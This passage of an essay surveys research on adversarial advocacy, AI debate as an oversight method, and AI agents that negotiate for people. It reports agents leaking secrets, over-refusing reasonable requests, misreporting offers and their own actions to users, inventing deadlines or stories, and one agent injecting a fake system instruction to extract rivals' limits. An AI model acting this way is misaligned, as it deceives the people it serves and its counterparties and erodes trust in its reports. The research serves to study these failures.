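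The arbitrator could offer a larger reward. The second search raises the investigator's chance of being paid by x(1 − 2x), which is 0.08 here, so the reward would have to reach K/[x(1 − 2x)], or $750. The investigator would then collect $360 on average for $120 of work. But if evidence is easy enough to find, no reward tied to the decision will make one person search both sides. At x = 0.6, one search produces a decisive result 60% of the time and two searches only 48%, so the second search lowers the investigator's chance of being paid.

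Now suppose the arbitrator instead hires two people and pays one only for a full refund and the other only for no refund. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability x(1 − x) = 0.24. A reward of K/[x(1 − x)] = $250 therefore covers each person's $60 search cost on average. Both investigators search, and the arbitrator pays an average of $120, which equals the combined cost of their searches. Neither investigator loses anything by finding evidence for their own side, so neither has a reason to stop early.

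Later work has qualified the result. If the buyer's evidence comes out first, the seller's investigator gives up because they can no longer win outright, unless restoring the default is also rewarded. Beniers and colleagues show that such rewards more than compensate the investigators for their effort. They find that having one side search first and the other respond reduces this excess, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less searching. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, also considers contracts that pay for the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

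In the version of the model that Beniers and colleagues use, investigators can't forge or hide evidence, and nobody can say anything false. The model therefore supports partisan searching for evidence, but not partisan bluffing.

### What Thibaut and Walker found

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and several colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in the laboratory. In one experiment, students judged an ambiguous case about a fight. The researchers first gave some students examples that led them to expect guilt. Everyone then heard the same facts, either from one neutral presenter or from two opposed ones. The earlier examples influenced verdicts less when two opponents presented the facts, much as Fuller and Randall would have predicted.

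A second experiment, less favourable to advocates, had law students act as investigators who could buy facts about a case. Those representing the side with the weaker facts kept buying for longer than those on the stronger side, so lopsided cases looked more evenly balanced to the judge than they were. This helps a party who would otherwise have had a careless defence, but it doesn't make the judge's picture of the case more accurate.

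The researchers also asked players accused of cheating in a business game to rate their hearings. Those who had their own advocate rated the hearing as fairer and were more satisfied with it, whether they won or lost. This is evidence for the argument from legitimacy, which depends on losers accepting results.

In 1978, Thibaut and Walker themselves recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, where the aim is a fair division, but control by a neutral third party where the aim is to find out what is true. The mileage dispute involves both aims. Critics soon pointed out limits in Thibaut and Walker's laboratory comparisons. The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška objected that the neutral presenter in the laboratory had little in common with a continental European judge, who reads the file and questions witnesses. The participants were also students playing a game, with much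 less at stake than real litigants.

### Two AI debaters or one AI adviser

AI researchers have been running a similar comparison, but to learn how people can check the work of systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare this setup with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

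Early results on debate depended heavily on the set-up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser when the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Much of the advantage appeared when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When everyone could see the same material, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer alone.

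More recent studies have looked at judges who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two AI debaters, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after they heard one adviser.

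The single adviser's average combines two very different results. Based on the study's counts, participants were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the true side and about 37% when it argued for the false one, compared with 70% in debate. On these figures, one adviser would match two debaters if it took the true side about 70% of the time, and would beat them if it did so more often. Hearing two opposed advisers protects participants against a bad one, but this protection is less valuable when a single adviser is reliable.

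Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing the arguing. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterward did not help.

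AI judges benefited from debate less reliably than people did. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. So the finding that debate helps people doesn't reliably carry over to an automated tribunal, especially one that uses a small model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dealt with the problem of the adviser who has to defend a falsehood. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem and argues for its own answer, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling good answers from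 bad, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

This supports partisanship much less than it first appears to, because the critic helped by providing a competent second opinion. It was free to agree, so it worked more like an independent inspector than an opposing lawyer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method borrowed from mediation on hard exam questions that two strong models had answered differently. In the debate version, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could change their answers. Small AI judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time after debates and 62.1% after the cooperative version. When the judges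 saw two separate arguments, with no exchange between the models, they were right 57.0% of the time.

In the cooperative version, the models nearly always agreed and the judge almost always adopted their answer, in effect deferring to them. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, though a weak judge may not know which one that is. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models reason honestly. Somewhat stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Opposition seems most useful when the judge can follow the argument and has some reason to distrust the people making it, conditions that are often met in a courtroom.

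### Bargaining without a judge

The argument from truth depends on someone who hears both sides and decides, and the van's sale has no such person. Fuller and Randall's version requires a tribunal that the advocates can keep from deciding too soon. Dewatripont and Tirole's requires a decision-maker who weighs what the advocates bring, and every debate experiment has a judge. The argument therefore offers very little justification for an AI agent that tells the buyer the floor is $14,000.

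The justification still applies to some extent. The buyer's own agent can test factual claims, for instance by asking for service records when the seller's agent gives a mileage. The chance that a failed deal ends up in court also discourages the worst lies. But an agent can't look up a reservation price in any records, and few people sue over $200.

The remaining arguments are loyalty and the buyer's freedom to walk away. These are good reasons to let an AI agent seek the best price for its principal and keep the principal's lowest acceptable price secret, but not to let it make false statements, because walking away protects only buyers who know roughly what they are turning down.

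Inequality between advocates makes matters worse, even where there is a judge. Suppose there is evidence on both sides of the mileage dispute, and each advocate has an 80% chance of finding the evidence for their own side. The arbitrator will see only the buyer's evidence in 16% of such cases. If the seller's advocate is a cheap agent with a 20% chance, the figure rises to 64%. An arbitrator who assumes that the seller's advocate offered no evidence because there was none will then be wrong in most such cases. The size of the gaps between real AI negotiators is an empirical question, but the argument from truth depends on the assumption that they are small.

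Giving both parties the same model may not make them equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched the views they gave when asked. If the model behind both agents tends to favour the view that private buyers should check a van for themselves, the seller gets the better advocate.

Since no bar can discipline an AI agent, one might hold it to a stricter duty of truthfulness than a lawyer, as Anthropic's constitution does with Claude. *The Ethics of the Adversary System* argues that imposing a stricter duty on lawyers would make litigation less accurate, because compliance would be hard to secure. Scrupulous lawyers would volunteer damaging facts and the rest would not, so clients would do best with the least scrupulous lawyer they could find.

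This objection is weaker against AI in one respect, because a developer can train the same standard of honesty into every copy of a model, which no bar association can do with its members. Compliance would still differ between developers, so a seller whose agent won't lie about the lowest price the seller would accept could be at a disadvantage against a buyer whose agent will lie about the highest price the buyer would pay. The disadvantage is probably modest, since an honest agent can decline to answer, and a counterparty who knows that the agent never lies has more reason to believe its claims.

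### When advocacy becomes cheap

Lawyers' fees used to limit which disputes got an advocate. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to argue over a $200 refund, but an AI agent can do it for almost nothing.

The best argument for AI advocates is that they could help people who now bargain alone. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Their opponents are often landlords, lenders and employers who have lawyers. Few of these cases fit Fuller and Randall's picture of two advocates holding a question open, because one side has no advocate. Luban's criticisms also lose some of their force here, because they are about lawyers who harm others on behalf of clients, and a tenant's agent that finds the right clause in a lease harms nobody.

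Low cost also reduces the incentive problem. If a search costs 60 cents instead of $60, the single investigator in the earlier example will look on both sides for a reward of $7.50 instead of $750. In the economic model, nobody can check whether an investigator looked on both sides, but a client could check an AI's search logs. So the economic case for hiring two partisans gets weaker as investigation gets cheaper and easier to inspect. The incentive problem would return if developers trained an assistant by rewarding it whenever a judge reached a decisive verdict, since that would teach it to stop after one search. And an AI with a blind spot will miss the same invoice however little its searches cost, which is a reason to add a second investigator built on a different AI model.

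An AI agent that takes one side can make work for other people. If the buyer's agent can write a ten-page claim about the mileage in a minute, the seller has to spend an evening answering it or get an agent too, and someone has to read both the claim and the answer. When each side paid for its own lawyer, the expense discouraged weak claims along with good ones. A small filing fee that the winner gets back would discourage mostly the weak ones. It wouldn't help with ordinary haggling, where no court can charge a fee and the buyer's agent can send the seller a hundred messages about the price of a van.

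## Do AI negotiators stay loyal to the party they act for?

Developers train language models to help whoever is talking to them. In an ordinary chat, that person is also the one the model works for. But an agent selling a van for someone talks mostly to the buyer, who would benefit greatly from learning the seller's lowest price. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, blame this training for agents that give way to the other side. They link the problem to sycophancy, a habit of deferring to the current speaker, which models pick up when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. The explanation is plausible, but Li and Shi measured how often agents fail and did not test the cause.

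If an AI agent sells a van for $12,100 when the seller would have taken $12,000, the price alone doesn't show whether the agent was disloyal or just bad at bargaining. An agent is disloyal if it disregards its principal's instructions or puts someone else's interests first, for example by telling the buyer that the seller would take $12,000. It might do this because the buyer is persistent, or because the company that supplies it gave it hidden instructions. An agent is incompetent if it tries to get a good price and fails, perhaps by opening at $13,000 with a buyer who would have paid $15,000. An agent that invents a rival offer is dishonest toward the buyer, even if the lie earns the seller more money.

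An agent can be generous and still be loyal to the person it acts for. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, one participant told Claude that they wanted colleagues to see them as nice and not as a haggler. An agent that gave way on price for that person would be acting on their wishes.

### Leaking secrets and refusing requests

Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a set of 75 test conversations that cover six kinds of failure. In each conversation, a principal gives the agent a task, along with private facts and limits, and another language model plays a counterparty.

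| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent reveals a fact it should withhold | It tells a car buyer that the seller would take $12,000 |
| Capitulation | The agent gives up the principal's position under pressure | It accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | The agent signals weakness without stating a secret fact | It remarks that the seller seems eager |
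| Authoring | The agent puts a secret or a concession in a document | It writes the seller's minimum into the advertisement |
| Moderation | The agent exposes somebody else's confidences | It names the witnesses to an incident |
| Sanity | The agent refuses a reasonable request | It won't summarise the seller's own notes for the seller |

An agent can make several of these mistakes within two replies. In Li and Shi's illustration, the owner of a used car is asking $15,000, will take no less than $12,000, and has told her agent to hide both that minimum and her eagerness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent says $12,000. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500 in cash and mentions two other cars to see that afternoon. The agent accepts and adds that the seller is pretty motivated. It has now revealed both things she wanted hidden and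 yielded to an ultimatum by accepting less than her minimum.

A strict ban on revealing secrets would have prevented only some of this, since the agent could still have accepted $11,500. An agent that refused to discuss anything would have avoided all of it, but would also be useless. The benchmark therefore includes harmless requests, such as a colleague asking for a bread recipe that the principal has said to share.

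Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core set of 36 conversations, each under three sets of instructions, and repeated the exercise five times. Nine models failed in less than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%.

The last three models leaked the least, although these figures make them look the worst at keeping secrets. They leaked in only 3% of runs but wrongly refused a request in 67%. The nine models with low failure rates leaked in 12% of runs and wrongly refused in 14%. In conversations that Li and Shi wrote later as a check, the three leaked in 1% of runs and seven of the nine leaked in 18%. There are no results for the other two. For someone selling a van, a leak is arguably worse than a refusal. If the agent won't write the advertisement, the seller can see that and write it themselves, but they may never learn that the buyer knows their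 minimum price.

The refusals may also have little to do with negotiation. Li and Shi did not test the three models on ordinary requests, so the models could be cautious about everything.

Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for agents. Under these rules, an agent should treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, decline questions without listing what it is withholding, and keep its offers strictly inside the principal's limit. In one comparison, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%. They did not help the three models that refused too much, and probably made them worse. The rules also led the agent to mistake its own principal for the adversary. This happened nine times in 12 conversations designed to provoke the mistake, and three times after Li and Shi labeled each message with its speaker.

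Li and Shi found the same trade-off when they trained models. They taught small models to imitate a larger one that followed the rules, repeated the training, tried several reward schemes and added more data, but no model both leaked little and refused little. Even the clearest improvement, a fall from about 48 failures to 39 in 108 runs, almost disappeared when a different AI judge scored the same conversations.

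Li and Shi's claim that the trade-off is a structural limit seems too strong, because most of their attempts to overcome it used models with only 8 billion parameters. Overall failure rates also ranged from about 5% to 20% among the nine better models, so some models seem to manage both tasks better than others. None of the 13 models tested is among the strongest available today.

Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills and pursues complaints by phone, so his employer has a commercial interest in the problem. Others can check the results because the code is public. Li and Shi warn that human counterparties could use kinds of pressure that their simulated ones did not.

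### What a leak can cost

PrincipalBench counts leaks without measuring what they cost the principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured that cost by scripting the counterparty's bargaining, so that every agent faced the same opponent. The tests covered refunds, medical bills, private sales and other consumer disputes and deals. In some tests, the principal tightened the limit halfway through or required the agent to ask before accepting certain offers.

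Liu first wrote a simple program that followed careful bargaining rules and won, on average, 70% of the surplus a faithful agent could have obtained. When the program stated its principal's limit in a single sentence but otherwise behaved the same, it won nothing, because the counterparty was scripted to offer exactly that limit and never improve on it. Liu notes that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know, so losing everything is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

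Liu then tested 17 open-weight language models. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23%. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, which a company would have missed if it judged its agents by how many deals they closed.

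The best model got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of tests and the worst in 6%, while the simple program did so in 92%. But Liu wrote the program knowing how the tests worked, and ran the models with little or no extended reasoning. Stronger models would probably do better, but they can still settle too easily. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of scheduling and marketplace bargaining, leading models usually finished the task but often accepted poor deals for the user. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but didn't solve the problem.

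### When one side has the better agent

Project Deal shows that people can do worse when a weaker agent represents them. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The deals from one of the all-Opus runs were real. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

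For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less than one represented by Haiku. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end of the scale meant unfair to one of them. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Averages near the middle could hide unfair deals in both directions, but the employees' rankings also showed no clear preference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus run higher and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. If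 users can't tell when their agent is doing badly, they have no reason to switch to a better one.

Telling Claude to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Items from sellers who gave this instruction sold for about $6 more, but mainly because those sellers had asked for higher prices to begin with. Anthropic doubts that Claude was ignoring its instructions, since one agent negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request.

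The participants were volunteers from one company who traded mostly cheap items with colleagues through one developer's models. The sample was too small for the lack of a significant effect to show that instructions make no difference. The estimated price gap could also be too large if Opus was better at choosing which deals to pursue.

Earlier experiments with other developers' models also found that the choice of model affected the deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. According to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents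 tended to pay around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally strong.

In the same experiments, agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. This failure is harder to classify, because it could be poor bargaining but it also disregards the instruction. If agents still do this, a van buyer who can afford $18,000 might do better by telling their own agent their limit is $14,000.

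### Knowing what the other side wants

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents' bargaining with what economic theory recommends. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller tried to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The theoretical benchmark was an equilibrium in which both sides bargain as well as they can given their beliefs, and revise those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive.

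The models in the main test reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Despite instructions to reject contracts that lost money for one side, the weakest of the three model tiers agreed to them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, which looks more like a calculation error than disloyalty.

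In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller, and Liang and Xu found the same when one OpenAI model faced another. But the pattern did not hold between developers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model in the test, got only 27% of the gains when it sold to top models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Anyone choosing an agent to sell a van would need to know how well it sells, and against which models, as well as its general capability.

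Instructions mattered much more here than in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side. These rates accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Telling an agent that its principal loses little by waiting may therefore help the principal more than telling the agent to be aggressive.

An agent can also have accurate information about the other side and still use it poorly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, they gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. A good negotiator acting for the seller would use the list to concede terms that matter to the buyer but not to the seller, and ask for something in return.

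The models used the information about the other side's priorities in their reasoning and often described those priorities correctly. But sellers who had the buyer's list of priorities did worse. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Sellers let buyers have the car model or interior they wanted without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

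When the same model acted as a buyer, it tended to withhold what it believed the seller wanted. A general habit of pleasing the other speaker cannot explain this difference between the roles, though the model may have learned that salespeople accommodate customers. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to name something to ask for with every concession. The models could state a sensible trade but could not build a series of offers around it. The requirement did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

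### Friendly agents and tough ones

The MIT competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that when agents give way too easily, making them tougher helps only up to a point. In the competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then faced each other in 180,098 negotiations. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and focused on one's own interests).

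Warm agents earned more overall than cold agents because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached agreement but ended more negotiations without one. Warm agents may score lower per deal partly because they reach agreement in difficult negotiations that a colder agent would have abandoned. A low-scoring deal lowers their average but is still better than no deal.

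MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", an agent told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible, did well on nearly every measure.

An agent can therefore be loyal without being cold. The van's seller loses up to $3,000 of surplus if a rude agent drives the buyer away, and little or nothing if a polite one holds firm on the price. However, Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will put up with rudeness. A landlord's agent, for example, may have little to gain from being kind to a tenant facing eviction.

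### When the principal joins in

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether involving the human user in the bargaining keeps an agent loyal. It covered 11,200 runs with eight models and seven bargaining games, with another language model playing the user. In runs without this simulated user, the agent started with a written description of the user's preferences. With the simulated user, the agent had to ask about those preferences, could consult the user during the bargaining, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

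| User's involvement | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the counterparty | Misconduct toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | 2.6% | Not possible |
| Replies only with neutral set phrases | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Talks at the start, then neutral | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Agents with an active user won 13.7% more on average. They generally opened with bolder offers and conceded in smaller steps. The gain came from what the user told them, since it disappeared when the user only said things like "I'll leave it to you". The gain was largest in simple contests over a price or a sum of money, and was not significant in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could benefit from trading one for another.

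Agents breached their loyalty to the user by misreporting offers, claiming to have done things they hadn't, and inventing deadlines to hurry a decision. One told its user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 committed such breaches in 50% of runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking for the user's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if the agent also supplies the facts on which the user decides. These figures don't mean that a user's presence makes agents less loyal, because an agent can't mislead a user who isn't there.

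Misconduct toward the counterparty roughly doubled with an active user, but most of it was inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation. In one case, an agent said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the rise was $200, which could be confusion rather than dishonesty. Invented urgency, such as threatening to turn to nonexistent buyers, rose from 0.2% of runs to 0.9%.

Agents were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand when they had a user (17.4% of runs) than when they didn't (2.9%). In one run, the user called a figure a strong target, not a hard minimum, and the agent falsely told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". The bar's rules would ordinarily let a lawyer do this, but Anthropic asks Claude not to in its constitution. The agent also disobeyed the user, who had told it not to invent a stricter limit.

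Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout, and only a weak one between exaggerated demands and payout. In these games at least, dishonesty brought the principal little or no benefit.

### Honesty and bargaining strength

Agents can say false things even when nobody asks them to and there is nothing to gain. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a free day with an employee's dog blamed its slow reply on being busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. The story did no harm in an office experiment, but if a van seller's agent made up a story about driving the van to work every day, the buyer could pay more as a result.

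In the MIT competition, one of the most successful agents at claiming value sent other agents a message disguised as a system instruction. It asked them to list three offers, ranging from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Other agents complied and revealed their limits. Both sides are at fault, the sender for dishonesty and the other agent for leaking confidential information. Developers can train agents to resist this trick without making them tougher about price.

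Training for bargaining strength can make a model less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, with exercises in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Opus 4.8, trained without those exercises, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

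This is one developer's experience with one set of exercises, so it does not show that every tough negotiator has to be dishonest. But it does mean that developers should measure honesty whenever they train models to get better deals. For example, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses a method called *SocialRL* to train a small, 4-billion-parameter model to represent a user more strategically in scheduling, price bargaining and other tasks. Developers could not tell from a higher price for the user whether such a model had learned to bargain well or to lie.

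### Do agents concede to be fair?

An agent might also give away the seller's money because it is concerned about the other side. This would be a different problem from incompetence, because a more capable agent with the same concern might give away just as much, but more deliberately.

Some results look like a concern for fairness. All nine models that Liang and Xu tested moved the split of the gains closer to even. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13% of the gains, but AI buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the more patient one, its equilibrium share was about 91%, but AI buyers got 71%. An agent that cared about fairness would behave like this, but so would one that split the difference because it couldn't work out the equilibrium. The results also weren't always close to even. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got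 91% of the gains on average.

The agents' messages don't settle the question either. Liang and Xu found that some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own gain. Those agents used fairness as a bargaining argument, as people often do.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and language models earned similar amounts in a trading game but used different strategies. People tended to trade within limits set by fairness, while the models made generous offers that the other side was likely to accept. A tendency to seek agreement is a simpler explanation for these offers than a concern for fairness. It also fits the car experiment, where sellers made concessions to buyers who were already doing better than the sellers were.

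If agents cared much about fairness or joint welfare, their agreements should also be reasonably even and leave few gains unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested this across 160 negotiation tasks. In 21.2% of cases, Claude reached a deal on or very near the efficient frontier, where neither side can gain without the other losing. Many of its agreements were lopsided, and only 8.5% were both efficient and reasonably fair. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%. These results are evidence against a fairness motive, but they don't rule it out, because an agent that tried to be fair but negotiated poorly could produce the same figures.

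AI agents can benefit the other side without aiming to. In the coloured-chip game, Zhu and colleagues found that when some players let an AI trade for them, players without its help gained 21.6% more surplus. The AI proposed better trades than people did. A trade went through only if someone else accepted it, so even an agent serving only its own player would look for trades that others wanted.

These experiments don't separate concern for the counterparty from the wish to close a deal. Researchers could separate them by making sure an agent selling a van knows the buyer will accept any price up to $15,000, then varying only what it hears about the buyer's circumstances. If the agent charged a wealthy collector $15,000 but charged $13,000 to a buyer who needed the van to keep a job, without any instruction from the seller to do so, fear of losing the sale could not explain the difference.

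## Do AI mediators improve agreements, and are they even-handed?

A mediator doesn't have to protect either side's price, so it can look for terms that suit both. But most of what it knows comes from the parties, who may have good reasons to mislead it.

### Why people mislead a mediator

Suppose the van's seller can make only one offer and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $13,000 or $15,000. The seller will accept no less than $12,000, so asking for $13,000 guarantees a gain of $1,000. Asking for $15,000 gains $3,000 half the time, or $1,500 on average. A seller who cares only about money therefore asks for $15,000, and half the time loses a sale that would have suited both sides.

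A buyer whose limit really is $13,000 can't convince the seller by saying so, because a buyer with a limit of $15,000 would say the same. A mediator who questions the buyer in private has the same problem. If the mediator passes the answer on, a buyer with a limit of $15,000 pays $15,000 if they admit it but saves $2,000 if they claim $13,000, so every buyer gives the lower figure. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, the buyer can safely be honest, but the seller still asks for $15,000.

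Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved that when two countries are on the brink of war, a mediator with no outside information and no power to reward or punish can't bring about any outcome that the two sides couldn't have reached by talking directly. It makes no difference how many rounds of talks there are, whether they are private, or which side the mediator favours. The result applies when each side can refuse a settlement and fight instead, and when each knows something the other doesn't, such as how much a war would harm it.

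In their proof, the two sides do the mediator's job themselves. Each announces its private information and a random number. The two numbers together select one of the outcomes the mediator might have recommended, with the same probabilities as under the mediator. Neither side can rig the draw, because it can't predict the other's number. Both are as willing to tell the truth as they were with the mediator, because the same answers lead to the same results. If either side then departs from the selected outcome, both reject the settlement, so neither gains by departing.

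Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed records of 688 disputes between states and found that mediators without an outside source of information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Mediators with such a source can help, as in 1990, when the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would benefit from a war. A mediator in the van sale rarely has comparable information. It could look up the prices of similar vans, but so could the buyer and seller.

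Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a broader limit in 1983. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises it, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if it must also make honesty each party's best strategy, leave both free to walk away, and use no outside money. The theorem applies when each party knows only its own walk-away price and can't be sure that a worthwhile sale exists.

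For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $16,000. Even the best procedure then misses every sale in which the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by less than $1,500. These missed sales make up about 44% of the worthwhile ones but only 16% of the total surplus, because they have the smallest gains. Even a more skilled mediator couldn't avoid this loss without another way to learn the parties' limits or money of its own to add.

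Mediators can do more than these results suggest, because both results assume that the parties already know what a deal is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets privately with each party in turn, proposing terms and helping them gradually discover the value of settling. In their model, this always allows an efficient settlement, which a one-off procedure can't achieve. The van's buyer, for instance, may not think about early handover until somebody asks. Fey and Ramsay also note that mediators can help when the parties need to coordinate. A mediator can therefore probably help more with delivery dates and paperwork than with price.

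How well AI mediators work also depends on what they know. In an experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), AI agents traded two resources either directly or through a mediator, which was a third copy of the same model. The mediator proposed a trade that each agent could privately refuse. When the mediator knew exactly what the resources were worth to each agent, total gains came close to the maximum. When it knew little, the agents did better trading directly, because they could learn from each other as they talked. The two versions also used different instructions, so information may not explain the whole difference.

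### Settling first and improving the deal afterwards

In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested post-settlement settlement as a way to make honesty safer. The parties first bargain as usual and reach a deal. A neutral third party then talks to each of them in private and proposes a new deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

Once the van's buyer and seller have agreed on $13,500, the buyer can admit to needing the van by Friday, because the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions that supports this. Suppliers knew which location the buyer wanted most for a project. Only 42% of bidders recommended it when asked before the auction, where competition would have driven down the price, but 94% of winners recommended it afterwards.

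The first deal protects the agreed price but doesn't settle who gets any new gains. If early handover of a van costs the seller $300 and is worth $800 to the buyer, the seller might get $750 for it by telling the mediator that it costs $700. But if the buyer also claims that it is worth only $600, the mediator will see no gain, and the parties will miss out on $500 of surplus. This is Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem again, on a smaller scale, because the parties risk losing only the improvement and not the sale.

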